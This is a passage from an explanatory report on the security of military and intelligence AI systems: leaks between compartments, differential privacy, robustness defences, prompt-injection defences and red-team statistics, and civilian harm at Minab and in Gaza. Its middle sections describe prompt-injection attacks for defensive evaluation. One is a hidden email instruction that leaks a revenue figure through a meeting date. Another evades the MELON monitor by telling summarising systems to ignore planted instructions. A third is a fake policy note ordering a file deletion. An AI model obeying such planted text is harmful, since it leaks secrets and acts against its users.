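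Suppose one compartment holds reports from an agent inside a port authority, and another holds satellite pictures of the port. An analyst cleared only for the pictures asks a model trained on both why three ships left early. The model may answer that port officials had warned of an inspection. The pictures could not show that, so the analyst can guess that there is a source in the port authority, even though the model quoted nothing from the reports.

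Developers could train the model to refuse such questions. But *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) cites tests in which GPT-4.1, then a strong model, struggled to follow several access rules that affected one another. Newer models may do better, but the right wording may still get past a refusal. Engineers also can't simply restrict access to the parameters that hold a secret because, according to *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), it is nearly impossible to separate restricted knowledge cleanly from a model's general abilities without damaging the model.

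Bhatt and colleagues propose letting a person use a fine-tuned model only if that person is cleared for every document it was tuned on. This prevents the leak as long as clearances are recorded correctly, but it can leave very few users. If each of 1,000 analysts had an independent 30% chance of being cleared for each compartment, about 27 could use a model trained on three compartments, and two or three could use one trained on five. Training a separate model for every combination of ten compartments would require 1,023 models.

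Add-on modules like AdapterSwap's save resources because the large model stays the same and the software loads only the modules a user is cleared for. But *Permit* (2026) warns that maintaining separate modules takes a lot of resources as roles and permission levels multiply. *DOMBA* (2024) combines two models trained on different groups of documents to suppress information that only one of them learned. This works less well when the groups share secrets, as compartments about the same country often would.

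### Leaving the data in a store

The main alternative is to keep the documents in a store that the model searches while it answers, after the software checks the user's clearance. As German describes it, an analyst who works on Iraq can't get an answer about secret sources in China, because the analyst's library contains no such documents and the model was never trained on them. Many systems also delete the question and answer at the end of the session. German's account relies partly on people whose companies sell these systems, but the reasoning is sound.

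If someone loses a clearance, or a document is found to be false, an administrator can update the document store and the next search will reflect the change. A model trained on the documents would need retraining. But Bhatt and colleagues argue that fine-tuning teaches a model a specialised field more effectively than retrieval does, and that each answer takes less computation because the model processes less text.

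Access checks need to cover the people who will receive a model's output as well as the person who asks for it. Bhatt and colleagues describe an attack in which Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting and hides an instruction telling her assistant to look up a project's revenue in millions and propose that day of the month. When Alice asks for a reply, the assistant finds a file giving $7 million and drafts a message suggesting 7 May. Alice sees nothing odd and sends it, which reveals the figure to Bob. An ordinary access check would not have stopped this, because Alice was allowed to read the file. Bhatt and colleagues propose that the assistant retrieve only what every recipient may see, or ask Alice for explicit consent. Under the first option, an assistant helping an analyst write to an ally would search only what the ally is cleared to see.

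Retrieval can also combine several documents that a user is cleared for into a conclusion more secret than any of them. It also depends on documents being labelled correctly. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a Pentagon memo blames outdated classification procedures for "dysfunction", and that the department now plans to try using AI to manage classification. If a model gives a document too low a classification, a retrieval system may show it to people who aren't cleared for it, though Bhatt's rule for trained models would fail in the same way.

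Retrieval is better than training for compartmented material because its mistakes are easier to undo. Training makes more sense for material that every user of the model may read, such as manuals and report formats.

### What differential privacy can promise

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can influence a trained model. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two data collections D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible results,

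Pr[ M(D) ∈ S ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[ M(D′) ∈ S ]

Engineers cap each record's effect on the parameters and add noise, which makes the result random. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection, and at zero the data could have no effect. Practical versions usually add a very small allowance for cases where the limit fails.

Suppose an enemy thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain report was in the training data. If the model was trained with ε-differential privacy, no test the enemy runs on it can raise those odds by more than a factor of e^ε.

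| ε | Largest factor | The 1% becomes at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 97% |

These are ceilings, and real attacks may fall far short of them. But at an ε of 8 the guarantee alone offers little comfort.

Differential privacy's guarantee covers single records, but an agent's cover name may appear in every report that agent ever sent. For a fact found in k records, the limit weakens from ε to kε. With 50 reports and an ε of 0.1, the limit is 5, which allows an attacker's odds on a guess to rise by a factor of e^5, or about 148. A guess held with 1% confidence could then reach 60%.

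The noise also reduces accuracy. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), Martín Abadi and colleagues trained a model to read handwritten digits. The model was right about 98% of the time without the protection, 97% with an ε of 8, and 90% with an ε of 0.5. Later methods have reduced this loss of accuracy, but Bhatt and colleagues report that large models often need a large ε to remain useful. They consider protection for whole groups of related records unworkable in practice. They stand to gain from that conclusion because their employer sells a product built on their access rule, though the arithmetic supports it.

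### How well governments protect the parameters

Very little is public about the security of any particular government model. RAND published the most detailed framework in 2024. It defines five levels of protection for parameters (also called weights), matched to five levels of attacker. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues extended it to the techniques developers use to build models. They think most leading developers may already take the measures required at the lower levels. The top two levels require measures such as isolated, shielded buildings and government-style staff vetting, some of which may be impossible without a government's help. The framework does not assess which developers have reached each level.

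Classified networks already have some of those features, so the military's copy of a model may be safer than the developer's original. That helps little if the two are nearly identical, because an enemy can steal whichever is easier to reach. CNN reports that Google's threat researchers see hackers increasingly targeting AI companies' models and source code. The number of originals to protect is also growing. By September, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work from Anthropic's models to other suppliers, according to Vincent, and officials now want several suppliers at once.

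Some parameters are not secret. The Pentagon's 2026 agreements for classified networks include Nvidia's Nemotron models, which are open for others to inspect and modify, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. The department can examine and adapt an open model without relying on the supplier. An enemy can also practise on the same starting model, so the only parameters left to protect are those the department changes itself.

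## How much do defences and testing reduce the risk?

Defenders can try to make the model harder to fool, or build the rest of the system so that a fooled model does less harm. Defences inside the model often work against attacks the designers have already seen, but most fail against an attacker who studies them first. Limits outside the model have a better record so far, although they can't stop a model from writing a false report. Testing shows how a system held up against its testers, but a real enemy may be more capable.

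### Training on attacked examples

The most direct defence is to attack the model while it is still learning. For each example, a program searches for the small change that raises the loss the most, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the changed version. Training therefore looks for the θ that minimises the average, over all examples, of

max over δ of L( f(x + δ; θ), y ), with no part of δ larger than ε

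where δ is the change to the input x. Researchers call this adversarial training. In 2019 Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, described it as the most successful defence that rests on experiments alone. It is expensive, because a ten-step attack on every example makes training take roughly ten times as much computation.

Training a model against attacks protects it only from the kind of change used in the training. A detector trained against faint changes to every pixel may still miss a bomber with tyres on its wings. The training program also has to keep searching for new attacks as the model learns. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on a fixed collection of old attacks quickly fail against new ones.

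### A guarantee for a single picture

Randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee. The software makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common label. An attacker's change shifts every copy slightly, but the noise is much larger than the change, so most copies keep their labels. Cohen and colleagues proved that the most common label stays the same as long as the size of the change is less than

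R = (σ/2) × [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

Here σ is the strength of the noise, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. The chance that a noisy copy gets the top label is at least p_A, and the chance that it gets any other particular label is at most p_B. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a distance along the bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.99 becomes 2.33. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the brightness values.

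If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.99 and p_B is 0.01, then R is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. The software has to estimate p_A from a sample. If it classifies all 300 fresh noisy copies as "truck", then p_A is at least 0.99 with 95% confidence.

A change of size 1 could turn one brightness value from black to white, or alter 1,000 values by 8 steps each on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Spread evenly over all 150,528 values of a picture like Lohn's castle, it would alter each by less than one step. Altering every value in that picture by 8 steps, the limit used earlier to explain his attack, is a change of size 12. Altering all 3,888 values in a printed patch 36 pixels wide by 100 steps each is a change of size 24.

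Cohen and colleagues tested smoothing on ImageNet, a public collection of pictures in 1,000 categories.

| Size of change | Right, with a guarantee | Right when nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

The guarantee is therefore valid, but it covers only changes much smaller than a painted roof. Stronger noise extends it to larger changes, but also hides details that the classifier needs. The guarantee is only that the label won't change, so if the classifier already calls a bus a launcher, it applies to that wrong label too. Smoothing also takes a lot of computing power. With 300 copies of each frame, a drone's video at 30 frames a second would need 9,000 runs of the model every second.

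Researchers have since improved on these figures, partly by combining smoothing with adversarial training. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes efforts to extend smoothing to other kinds of input change, and a series of negative results about smoothing.

### Spare models and scrambled inputs

RAND tried two cheaper defences on the small image classifier from its secrecy experiment. An armed force could train several models on separate parts of its data, use one, and replace it with a spare if an enemy stole it. The enemy would then have perfect knowledge of a model that was no longer in use.

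Zhang and colleagues found that spare classifiers, kept to replace one that is stolen, were weaker because each was trained on less data. Against an attacker who knew nothing about the model, a classifier trained on all the data was right 18% of the time, while three classifiers each trained on a third of the data were right only 10–12% of the time. An attacker with the original classifier's full parameters cut its accuracy to 8%. Switching to a spare after a theft would therefore raise accuracy by 2 to 4 points, but using the weaker classifiers would lower it by 6 to 8 points until a theft occurred. The team thought spares might make sense only where theft was very likely.

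They also shuffled the pixels of every picture in a way an enemy would find hard to copy. Attacks became much less effective, however much the attacker knew about the model. But shuffling destroys local patterns such as edges, which image models use to recognise objects, and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 20 percent. The original accuracy was 73%, so it fell to 53% if the drop was in percentage points, or to about 58% if it was relative to the original.

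If we take the better figure and assume that shuffling stops attacks completely, it reduces total errors only when the enemy attacks more than about 27% of the pictures, which few enemies could do. This is because the plain classifier is right on 73% of clean pictures and 18% of attacked ones. The defence might still be worthwhile if the attacked pictures were the most important ones, but its users would have to accept many more mistakes on clean pictures.

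### Why a perfect test score can mean so little

A detector is a separate model that reads inputs or outputs and blocks anything that looks like an attack. Suppose a detector gets a perfect test score by blocking all 1,000 of the planted instructions that its developers have collected. If an enemy then writes 200 new instructions and the detector misses one in 50, about four will get through. The enemy can then reuse those and succeed nearly every time.

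Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapt to the defence they face. Some were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop users from getting around a model's restrictions. The researchers' programs proposed an attack, observed the result, altered the attack and tried again. The researchers also held a competition in which more than 500 people tried to defeat the defences. Attackers' success rates were originally reported as near zero for most of the 12 defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

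| Defence against prompt injection | How it is meant to work | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text with special symbols | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| PIGuard | Uses a detector to screen the text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

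Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences in the table, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign.

The attack on MELON shows how attackers can adapt to a defence. MELON runs the model once with the user's request, then again with that request replaced by a request for a summary. If the model takes the same action both times, the document must have prompted it, and MELON raises an alarm. The attackers' program added a line telling any system that was only summarising the text to ignore the planted instructions. The harmful action then appeared in the first run but not in the second.

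Detectors failed partly because a planted instruction can look like ordinary office business. In one successful attack, a note said company policy required deleting a tracking file whenever someone moved a meeting. A stricter detector would catch more of these notes but also block more genuine ones. At Maven's 6 million pages a day, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of pages would produce 60,000 false alarms daily.

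These success rates are for very well-equipped attackers. Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers had ample computing power, and their program could see how strongly the detector flagged each attempt. An enemy who hides a sentence on a laptop can get such feedback only by practising on a similar commercial model first.

### What later studies found

Later studies have also found that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones, though the size of the difference varies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the two kinds of attack on several defences for a small language model. The strongest fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, while the strongest adaptive attacks succeeded 41.8% of the time.

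The best models have also become much harder to fool. By autumn 2026, attacks written by people in a large public competition worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind asked whether this meant the problem was solved. They assigned 16 AI agents to each of 100 scenarios. The agents shared notes and could make up to 320 attempts between them.

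Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model, withstood the first 150 attempts in 87% of scenarios and all 320 in 66%. For the slightly older Gemini 3.8 Flash, the figures were 34% and 10%. Three leading open models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) withstood all 320 attempts in only 1% of scenarios, although they do well on ordinary tests of ability.

Google tested its own models with the defences that normally surround them switched off. The planted instructions were harmless, such as telling a model that was booking a lesson to record someone's health measurements. Kurakin and colleagues chose them to measure whether a model follows an outsider's instructions, not whether it recognises harmful ones. A model might refuse plainly harmful instructions more often. But an attacker can combine routine steps, such as listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals, to hold the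 files to ransom.

Test results also depend on the method of attack. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) adapted two older automated methods to agents and found, according to Kurakin and colleagues, that the kind of mathematical optimisation used on images is less effective against newer and larger language models. A tester who relied on that method alone could overestimate how well a model resists attack.

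### Limits on what the system may do

Ordinary software can block a harmful action even when planted text has changed what the model does. Suppose an agency's agent reads the captured laptop from the earlier example. A program outside the model could let the agent save a summary in the analyst's folder but block it from sending email once it has opened a captured file. The planted sentence could still make the model try to send an email, but the program would block the attempt however the sentence was worded, because its rule doesn't depend on the text.

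*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares several systems of this type. Progent checks each action against a list of rules, and in its developers' tests it cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%. CaMeL tracks where each piece of information came from and who may receive it, and it stopped every attack of the kind it was designed for. With CaMeL, the agent completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% without it, and used nearly three times as many tokens.

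Those tests used fixed attacks, which had also made the defences that Nasr's team broke look stronger than they were. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for LaunchSafe, therefore tried an adaptive attack on Progent. Progent had cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. They tested one small model with one handwritten attack, and they say the result isn't conclusive.

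A larger experiment had similar results. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 adaptive attacks that tried to extract secrets. Every defence that depended on the model eventually failed. A filter in ordinary code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. However, such a filter would have much more trouble recognising a newly worded description of a secret agent than a known password, which code can easily search for.

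These systems also depend on information being labelled with its correct source. If an analyst pastes a captured page into the chat, the software may treat it as the analyst's own words.

The larger gap for intelligence work is that limiting a model's actions does not make its summaries accurate. In the Chinese ship case, the chatbot's false answer was enough, without it sending a message or deleting a file. An agency could narrow the gap by giving a model access only to the captured pages and having it enter the date, place and quantity of fuel on a form. Ordinary software would then compare the form with secret records. A planted sentence could still put a false number on the form, but it could not make the software leave out records that contradict that number.

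### When three sensors do worse than one

Lohn's case for redundant components is an argument, not a test result, and a fatal accident in 2018 shows how redundancy can fail.

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, and Zhang and colleagues studied the official investigation to find out why these had not been enough. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, the software reclassified her at least six times. Each time it treated her as a new object and discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. When it labelled her "other", it treated her as stationary.

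The car seems to have relied on whichever sensor reported something, without combining their readings. But a majority vote would not have saved the pedestrian, because two of the three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly. A person pushing a bicycle was an unusual input for more than one of them.

Taking a majority vote among several sensors improves accuracy when most of them are usually right, but reduces it when most are usually wrong. Suppose three sensors each recognise an object 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote is then right 97% of the time. For an unusual object that each sensor recognises only a third of the time, the vote is right 26% of the time, which is worse than a single sensor.

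The rule for combining sensors also determines how many of them an enemy has to fool.

| The system reports a target if | To hide a real target, fool | To create a false one, fool |
|---|---|---|
| Any sensor detects it | All three | One |
| Two of the three detect it | Two | Two |
| All three detect it | One | All three |

A force searching for hidden launchers might choose the first rule and send a person to check each report. The same rule would be dangerous in a weapon that fires without human approval, because a single decoy could trigger it. Civilians near a possible target are safer under the last rule, though it makes a real launcher easier to hide.

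Zhang and colleagues recommend software that keeps a running record of each object and matches new detections to it, even when the label changes. Uber later changed its software to keep earlier positions this way, and the investigators reported that the updated system would have prevented the collision. But they were assessing a fix for an accident, and an enemy who understood the new software might look for a way to make it join two different vehicles into one track.

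### When a person is an independent check

Human review reduces the risk only to the extent that people reject wrong outputs:

chance that an error gets through = chance that the model is wrong × chance that the reviewer accepts it when it is wrong

If a model is wrong 1% of the time and reviewers catch nine errors in ten, 0.1% of outputs are uncaught errors. If reviewers mostly defer to the model and catch only one error in ten, the figure is 0.9%, barely lower than with no review. Psychologists call this deference automation bias. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, a commentary, warns that language models encourage this bias because they present recommendations fluently, with precise coordinates.

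A reviewer adds an independent check by looking at evidence that the model did not select or summarise. A reviewer who opens the original picture may see that a "launcher" is a bus, but would have little basis for disagreeing with the model after reading only its label, score and written summary. Looking at the original picture does not help if the enemy has built a decoy good enough to fool people.

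The time available for review also matters. War on the Rocks reports that Maven helped produce about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, and that the programme has since claimed 5,000 in a day. A cell of 20 people, the size in the US Army exercises, with half on duty at any time, could give each target about 14 minutes of one person's attention at the lower rate and less than three at the higher one. The real operation presumably had more staff, but reviewers would still need five times as many hours to take the same care at the higher rate.

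People who review only what the model has detected can't correct its misses. A force can partly fix this by having people check a random sample of the pictures the model dismissed. If they check 1% and the enemy's camouflage appears in 300 dismissed pictures, they have a 95% chance of checking at least one of those 300. They would probably learn about the camouflage too late to find the first vehicle it hid, but in time to find later ones.

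### Stopping and falling back

A system also needs a safe fallback for when its sensors disagree or its operators suspect an attack. For example, a drone can return to base, operators can revoke an AI agent's permissions, and an analyst can go back to reading documents without a chatbot.

Zhang and colleagues compare the contest between attacks on AI systems and defences against them to the one over radar and radio in the Second World War, when each side had to notice quickly that the enemy had defeated a device, withdraw it and issue a new one. They estimate that developing a software update for an AI system would take days to weeks, deploying it could take hours, and retraining staff would take weeks. How long it takes to notice an attack depends largely on luck and on how often people make spot checks.

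During those weeks people have to do the work without the system. A targeting cell of 20 can't do by hand what once took more than 2,000 people, so the fallback works only if commanders accept a slower pace. If they don't, they may be tempted to keep using a system they no longer trust.

An enemy can also trigger the fallback on purpose. If a drone turns back whenever its camera and radar readings conflict, a cheap decoy that fools only the camera will send it home. This is usually much better for civilians than a strike on the wrong building, but it can make the army's mission fail.

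### What 300 failed attacks prove

A red team that breaks into a system has proved that the weakness exists. If it fails, the result is much harder to interpret. Suppose the team makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. The true chance of success per attempt, p, could still be above zero. The largest value that would produce 300 failures in a row at least 5% of the time comes from

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

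If n independent test attacks all fail, the 95% upper bound on an attack's chance of success is roughly 3/n. Even a 1% chance per attempt would give an enemy with 100 independent attempts about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

| Tests without a success | Upper bound per attempt | Upper bound for an enemy with 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Above 99.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
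| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

These are the worst cases consistent with the test results, so the system may be much safer. But ruling out a risk above 1% from a patient enemy would take about 30,000 failed red-team attacks, rather than 300.

Attack attempts are rarely independent of one another. Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, cited by Narisetty and colleagues, show attacks succeeding 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the figure for 100 attempts would be 99%. Some targets are evidently much harder than others, so repeated attempts on them add little. For the same reason, testing 300 versions of one idea may reveal little more than a few independent attempts would.

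A bigger problem is that the calculation applies only to attackers similar to those used in testing. In the main comparison by Kurakin and colleagues, Gemini 4 Argon resisted three weaker attacking models in all 100 scenarios, with 150 attempts in each. The usual calculation would put the upper bound for those attackers at 3% of scenarios, but when Argon itself was the attacker, it succeeded in 13%.

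People may also find what programs miss. On a selected set of cases, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in every case. The later results on Gemini suggest that programs are catching up, so a careful test would use both. Testers would also repeat it whenever the supplier updated the model, because the old results would describe a model no longer in use.

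Research papers can make attacks look more effective than they are. Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce some published attacks and suspected that the papers had shown only their best examples. They advised the Pentagon to repeat such attacks itself and measure their success rates on the models it uses.

### Military red-teaming

DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme, which began in 2020, paid for research on defences and for shared tools to test them, including an open platform called Armory. These tools let different teams run the same attacks, which makes their results easier to compare. They don't show how well a detector on a particular drone would work against an enemy who had captured a drone of that type.

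SABER's exercises are meant to help determine how serious these attacks would be in battle. DARPA launched them five years after GARD began, which suggests that the earlier research had not settled the question.

A public record of military red-teaming would ideally give the number of attempts, what the attackers knew and which safeguards were switched on. Armed forces have good reason to keep some of this secret, because a list of successful attacks would help an enemy. But without those details, readers can learn almost nothing from a statement that a system has "passed red-teaming".

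### Independent testing in 2026

Developers have an interest in good results, so the Pentagon has a separate office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to check whether weapons of all kinds work before troops depend on them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), which reports an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog. The number had risen to 45 by September.

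The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, as some finished testing or ended. But the number of programmes per post still rose, from about two before the cuts to nearly four. The office also lost its contractors. Staff told GAO that they now handled weapons outside their expertise and lacked some skills in electronic warfare, which SABER's red team is expected to use. GAO warned that flawed weapons could reach troops but did not identify a case where this had happened.

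Hegseth's memo said the cuts would save $300 million a year and make the forces more efficient. He has also argued for taking more risk in buying weapons to reduce risk in operations. That can make sense if an old system is failing and a new one is clearly better. It is harder to justify when the new system may have a weakness that an enemy can wait to exploit until a war, because problem-free use in peacetime is little evidence that no such weakness exists.

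Oversight of AI in particular is also short of staff. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October, the Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. That month, the division responsible for the safe and lawful use of AI had filled three of its ten posts, as Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete.

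The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt leading commercial models within 30 days of their release. It also created a board that can waive testing requirements unless they are written into law, according to War on the Rocks. Thirty days is enough for a good deal of automated testing. The DeepMind experiment, for example, needed at most 32,000 attempts per model, or about 1,070 a day if spread over 30 days. But 30 days is far too short for field exercises like SABER's, which last nine months, and it leaves little time to fix whatever the testers find.

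The UK Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI requires project teams to test and evaluate their systems throughout each system's working life. The directive can't show how thorough the tests are or what the results were.

In August 2026 the Pentagon withdrew its public reports on weapons testing, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). The department said enemies could use AI to combine unclassified details from 25 years of reports into a map of American weaknesses, according to Lebanon24's *البنتاغون يحجب تقارير اختبار الأسلحة.. مخاوف من إخفاء العيوب؟*, which relays an article from the American outlet Responsible Statecraft. The worry is reasonable, but secrecy made a difference of only about 10 percentage points in accuracy in RAND's small experiment, and an enemy who captures a drone can study its model without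 any report. Withdrawing the reports also makes it harder for people outside the department to press it to fix the flaws.

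## How do these systems expose civilians?

A military's use of machine learning can put civilians at risk even if they are far from any soldiers. An error in target data can cause a missile to hit a school. Jamming meant for drones also reaches airliners, and a data centre that runs military software may also run a bank's. Hospitals and power companies buy some of the same models as armed forces, and intelligence agencies keep records on millions of people who are not suspected of anything.

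Of these five routes, the evidence is strongest for bad target data and jamming, and weakest for shared models. It also matters whose civilians are at risk, because people can vote against their own government or sue it, but rarely have either option against a foreign one.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, but officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry told Bloomberg that US forces carried out the strike.

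The building was once part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite pictures that between 2013 and 2016 it was fenced off from the base and gained three public entrances, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, still labelled it a military target when it passed the data to US Central Command. An analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not linked to the main target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that this database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and that its replacement is years late.

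The Maven Smart System received the old label along with the other potential targets, and it listed the site among those recommended for the first day. Staff used to spend hours preparing such lists. Before the attack on Iran, Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes.

Old records become dangerous when an armed force uses many of them at once. If a fraction r of sites changes use each year, the share of labels that are wrong after t years is

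1 − (1 − r)ᵗ

If only one site in 200 changes use each year, about 3.4% of seven-year-old labels will be wrong, or 34 in a list of 1,000 sites. Software that ranks the list by military value will include those 34, and faster ranking leaves people less time to find the errors.

Accounts differ on how far Maven was to blame. The officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied on it too much and expected it to flag out-of-date intelligence, though it is not clear why. Palantir, which makes Maven, said it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. According to CNN's sources, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain warnings to re-verify old intelligence, but officials ignored them for "expediency".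 Both accounts could be true if the warnings appeared in a different program from the one staff were relying on.

Palantir has since enabled Maven to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some. Such an automatic check was therefore probably feasible before the war, but it might have missed the school if it had no access to the 2019 note or recent pictures.

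Human reviewers might also have caught the error. After a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021, the Pentagon built up teams to prevent civilian harm. Defense Secretary Hegseth then cut most of them, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and because commanders had decided not to involve them. Their work includes mapping the civilians around a target, so they might have looked at evidence that the target list left out. The officials said it was unclear whether that would have been enough.

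### What the Minab evidence establishes

The outdated label is the best-supported part of the account, because several news organisations reported it from their own sources and anyone can check the satellite pictures. The claim that staff relied too heavily on AI rests on unnamed officials describing an unpublished report. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Pentagon officials intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. Bills in both houses of Congress would force its release.

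The reporting does not establish that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school, as The New Indian Express notes in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. The Decoder writes that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but this does not show that the school was among them. None of these accounts points to enemy tampering. Minab is a case of ordinary error, although a false record planted by an enemy could have led to a strike in the same way.

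It is also unclear why the site was targeted. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was there, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Bloomberg's sources mentioned only a building wrongly listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, told Congress that the school was on an active cruise missile base, according to Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*. The UN mission found no evidence of any military use of the school itself.

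Lawyers disagree about how serious the failure was. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, written before most of these details came out, argues that failing to check years-old data on a fixed site itself violated the laws of war, but that a war crimes prosecution was unlikely because it would require intent. The UN mission found in September that the United States had acted recklessly, knowing there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building, and called the strike a war crime. It reached the same conclusion about a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd that killed or injured 22 civilians. Central Command denies carrying out that attack, and the reports do not connect it to AI.

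Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an armed force can't use AI to shorten the time for checking targets and then cite lack of time as a reason for not checking them. This seems right for a fixed building hit on the first day of a war that the attacker had planned, because the attacker chose the pace. It would be harder to apply to a missile launcher about to fire.

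### Lists of people in Gaza

The error at Minab involved a building, but software can also misidentify people. Human Rights Watch has documented four digital tools that Israel's military has used in Gaza, some of which use AI. It says the tools rely on faulty data and rough approximations. The best known is Lavender, which uses data on people's social connections, communications and movements to identify suspected militants.

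In the first six weeks of the war, Lavender reportedly marked as many as 37,000 Palestinian men as potential targets, according to Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* (2026). Internal Israeli reviews reportedly found it to be 90% accurate. Dawn's figure of about 3,700 people wrongly listed appears to be 10% of 37,000, not a count of known mistakes. The true number could be higher or lower, depending on which names the reviewers checked and whom they counted as a militant. Israel's military has denied using AI to identify militants and has described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

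People sometimes spent as little as 20 seconds reviewing a name. At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or roughly five weeks of full-time work. Displaced people often change phone numbers, and the software could mistake this for the behaviour of a militant. A reviewer can confirm in 20 seconds that a name belongs to a man, but would hardly have time to find out why he keeps changing his number.

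A correct identification can also put civilians at risk. Another tool, "Where's Daddy?", alerted the military when a listed man entered his family home, where a strike could kill his relatives. The accuracy figure therefore leaves out much of the danger.

Misidentification can also lead to detention. In *Israel Deploys Expansive Facial Recognition Program in Gaza* (2024), Sheera Frenkel reported that soldiers detained the Palestinian poet Mosab Abu Toha after facial recognition picked him out at a checkpoint. They later released him. Israeli officers told her that the program had wrongly flagged other civilians as wanted militants, but gave no error rate.

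There is good evidence of how the Israeli military used these tools in Gaza, but little reliable evidence of how many people their errors killed. Nobody outside the military can link a particular death to a particular entry on a list. In both wars, nearly all the people exposed this way were not citizens of the country using the software. That country's citizens may still face the consequences, as Americans might have if US forces had boarded the Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake.

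### Jamming that reaches airliners and ships

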